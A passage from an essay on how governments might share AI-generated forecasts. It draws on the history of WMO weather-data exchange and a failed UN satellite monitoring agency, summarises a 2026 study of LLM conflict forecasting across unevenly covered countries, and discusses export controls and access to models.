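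WMO (2021) replaced the resolution with a policy that also covers rivers, oceans, ice and space weather. It renamed the two classes "core" and "recommended" data and kept governments' right to choose, but added that exchange can't last without reciprocity. WMO (2023) explains that the policy doesn't in principle create new duties by itself, because the specific obligations are in the organisation's technical regulations.

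### The satellite agency that nobody built

In 1978, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had the most detailed satellite images, a French Government memorandum proposed a UN agency that would use such images to check disarmament agreements and investigate crises. The agency would start with a centre for analysing images supplied by the two countries. It would then build stations to receive data directly from their satellites, and finally launch its own. If one state accused another of threatening it, the agency would need the accused state's consent to investigate, though the Security Council could also order an investigation.

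The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, but both superpowers abstained. The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) reported that building the agency in stages was technically feasible. The UN's experts thought the agency would need images showing details about half a metre across, which only a few national systems could provide. They left open how it should handle sensitive data. None of the listed experts was American or Soviet.

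In its reply, published by the United Nations, the United States called the agency neither feasible nor desirable in the near future. It said members would have to decide which places to photograph and what the pictures showed. If every decision needed unanimity, the agency would soon be paralysed, but many states wouldn't accept a majority vote on matters vital to their security. Giving all members all the data would reveal secrets, while restricting access would offend those left out. The United States also thought that an agency dependent on images selected by others was unrealistic, and that one with its own satellites might cost as much as the whole UN budget.

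Cost was probably not the deciding factor. According to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (1986), the final UN study, *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), put the annual cost well below 1% of the world's military spending. In 1982, the General Assembly voted 126 to 9 to continue planning, with the Soviet Union now opposed and the United States still abstaining. Dorn reports that the assembly had not formally considered the proposal since 1983. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (1994), Hashimoto called for its revival.

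### Why the weather system survived

Every country has weather observations that others need. Suppose a forecast made from a country's own weather stations saves it $20 million a year in storm damage, and one made from every country's stations saves it $100 million. The country would have to earn more than $80 million a year from selling its data to make leaving the exchange worthwhile, so it has a reason to share even if nobody can force it to. The satellite powers had no such reason to share their pictures, because most other states had nothing comparable to offer in return.

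Weather forecasts are easier to share than military ones because a storm doesn't change course when someone predicts it, and one country's warning rarely harms another. An army that knows where satellites are looking can hide its tanks. Even so, the exchange of weather data nearly collapsed when the data became commercially valuable, so a long tradition of cooperation would not be enough to protect sharing.

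Governments later made a similar distinction between civilian and military satellite images. In 1986, the UN adopted principles under which states should share civilian images of the Earth's surface on reasonable terms. Dorn notes that the principles covered natural resources, land use and the environment, but not military surveillance.

Forecasts of epidemics, famines and floods are much like weather forecasts. A rich country that wants early warning of a new disease needs clinic records from poor countries, so poor countries have something to trade for access to forecasts, although a government may hide an outbreak to protect its tourism. States would be much less willing to share forecasts of troop movements or a rival's lowest acceptable offer, which are more like spy photographs.

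States can become more accepting of a technology once they have it themselves. The Soviet Union campaigned against American spy satellites at the UN until 1963, then dropped its usual objections once it apparently had its own. Khrushchev even offered to show satellite photographs to Belgium's foreign minister. If most governments had good AI forecasters, they might likewise find some sharing less threatening.

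### The same model can give different foresight

Giving every government the same AI model would not give them equally good forecasts. A model may have much more information about some countries than about others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested this on armed conflict in 22 countries. Between January 2020 and February 2026, English-language media published 0.29 articles for each violent event or protest in Myanmar and 63.9 for each one in Israel.

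Nemkova asked the models Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths from fighting over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The test had 660 cases, 30 from each country. Nemkova also tried three simple methods. The first always predicted yes, and the second predicted yes if deaths had recently been rising quickly. The third was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which used eleven measures of recent violence but not the country's name.

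The results are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of escalations that a forecaster caught and P is the share of its alarms that were right. In the neglected countries, 53 of the 210 cases were escalations. A forecaster that always answers yes catches all 53 but is right only 25.2% of the time, so it scores 2 × 0.252 × 1/1.252 = 0.403.

| Forecaster | Neglected countries | Middle group | Heavily covered countries |
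|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Yes if deaths were rising quickly | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama with past event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with past event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

In the neglected countries, Llama answered yes every time. GPT-4o's alarms there were right 22% of the time, slightly less often than alarms raised at random. In the heavily covered countries, GPT-4o never raised an alarm, so it missed all the escalations, though there were only five.

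Nemkova writes in the abstract that logistic regression beat both models in every group where a comparison was possible, but Llama had a slightly higher F1 score in the neglected countries. Although the scores were close, the regression caught 34 of the 53 escalations with about 117 alarms, while Llama needed 210 alarms to catch all 53. An aid agency that could respond to only half of the alarms would prefer the regression. Even so, only 29% of the regression's alarms were right, compared with 25% for choosing at random.

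Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones without really forecasting. Giving them more evidence lowered their scores in all but the heavily covered countries, but that evidence was only the number of violent events in three earlier months. The regression also used the number of deaths in the most recent 30 days, which matters a great deal when the question is whether deaths will rise above their recent level. The comparison is therefore unfair and doesn't show that the language models would fail with good evidence.

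Neither model could search the news, and both are much weaker than the AI forecasters that matched professionals in 2026. The strongest systems might do much better, but even with a search tool they would find fewer reports about Myanmar than about Israel, because fewer are written.

One government could therefore find the same model much more useful than another does. Nigeria and Somalia each had seven escalations in the test. GPT-4o raised four alarms for Nigeria, three of them correct, and nine for Somalia, only one of them correct. These numbers are small, and media coverage can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4o also missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia, which had more coverage than Somalia. But a Somali official who had read about the model's good results elsewhere would have had no warning that it did badly in Somalia. Nemkova points out that most humanitarian organisations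 can't run such tests themselves.

Local knowledge can matter as much as news coverage. According to *A Framework of Prediction Technologies*, the American system EMBERS missed two outbreaks of unrest in Latin America because it lacked linguistic and cultural understanding. A government with enough local analysts to check the forecasts could correct such mistakes.

### What could cut a state off

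The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls make it harder to train a strong model, but they do much less to stop a government from using one. At $1.40 per question, which is what makers of good forecasting bots spend, 1,000 forecasts a day would cost about $511,000 a year. A government could rent that much computing power abroad without owning any advanced chips, unless the seller refused.

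AI companies can refuse to serve particular countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their services in China. A company could also stop serving a country during a dispute between that country and the company's own government, so a foreign ministry that relied on the company might lose access to forecasts when it needed them most. Even while the service worked, the ministry would be sending its questions to a company that a rival government could pressure.

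In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of export bans and restrictions. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An AI forecaster trained on Chinese state secrets would almost certainly fall under this ban, but China would be very unlikely to share one even without it.

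The draft rules would still leave foreign governments some ways to use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send questions to a model running on the developer's computers. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. A foreign government could therefore keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, though it would be less certain of getting the next one.

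### What could connect it

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, but they offer the most reliable access because a government can keep its own copy. The government would still need search tools, local data and people to run the model. Several small countries could share these costs. They could also pool their records of past crises, which would help correct a model that had little information about their region.

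A shared early-warning system could begin with dangers states already want to warn each other about. UN agencies already use CAST's forecasts of political violence, which a shared system could build on. Dorn describes a Swedish idea from the 1980s for a European centre that would collect and distribute satellite data but leave each country to interpret them. Members of a forecasting network could similarly share data without agreeing on a single forecast. This would avoid some political disputes, but countries without skilled analysts would benefit less.

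An international forecasting body would help those countries more. It could run several models and send the same forecasts to all its members. Unlike the satellite agency, it wouldn't have to wait for a superpower's equipment, because it could start with open-weight models and public data. It also wouldn't need a vote on every question. Each of the UN's 193 members could ask ten questions a week, with the answers going to everyone, for about $140,000 a year in computing. Staff, data and testing would cost far more.

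If every member could ask anything, one could use the answers to plan an attack on another. The members would have to agree on forbidden subjects, and the arguments about voting that troubled the satellite agency would return. A ban on all military questions would be easier to agree on, but it would also block the warnings that might prevent a war. Requiring consent from the state a question is about wouldn't help much either, since a government planning an attack would refuse.

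In 2026, the UN discussed access to AI mostly in general terms. At its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for wider access for the billions of people who can't use AI, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). His priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he called on governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI's risks. None of these appeals gives a state the right to use a frontier model.

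Governments would be most likely to accept a forecasting body that started with floods, food shortages and disease, then took on harder subjects if its record was good. Such a body could give a small state much better warning of a famine, but in a border negotiation that state might still face a rival with a stronger private model and a spy in the small state's cabinet.
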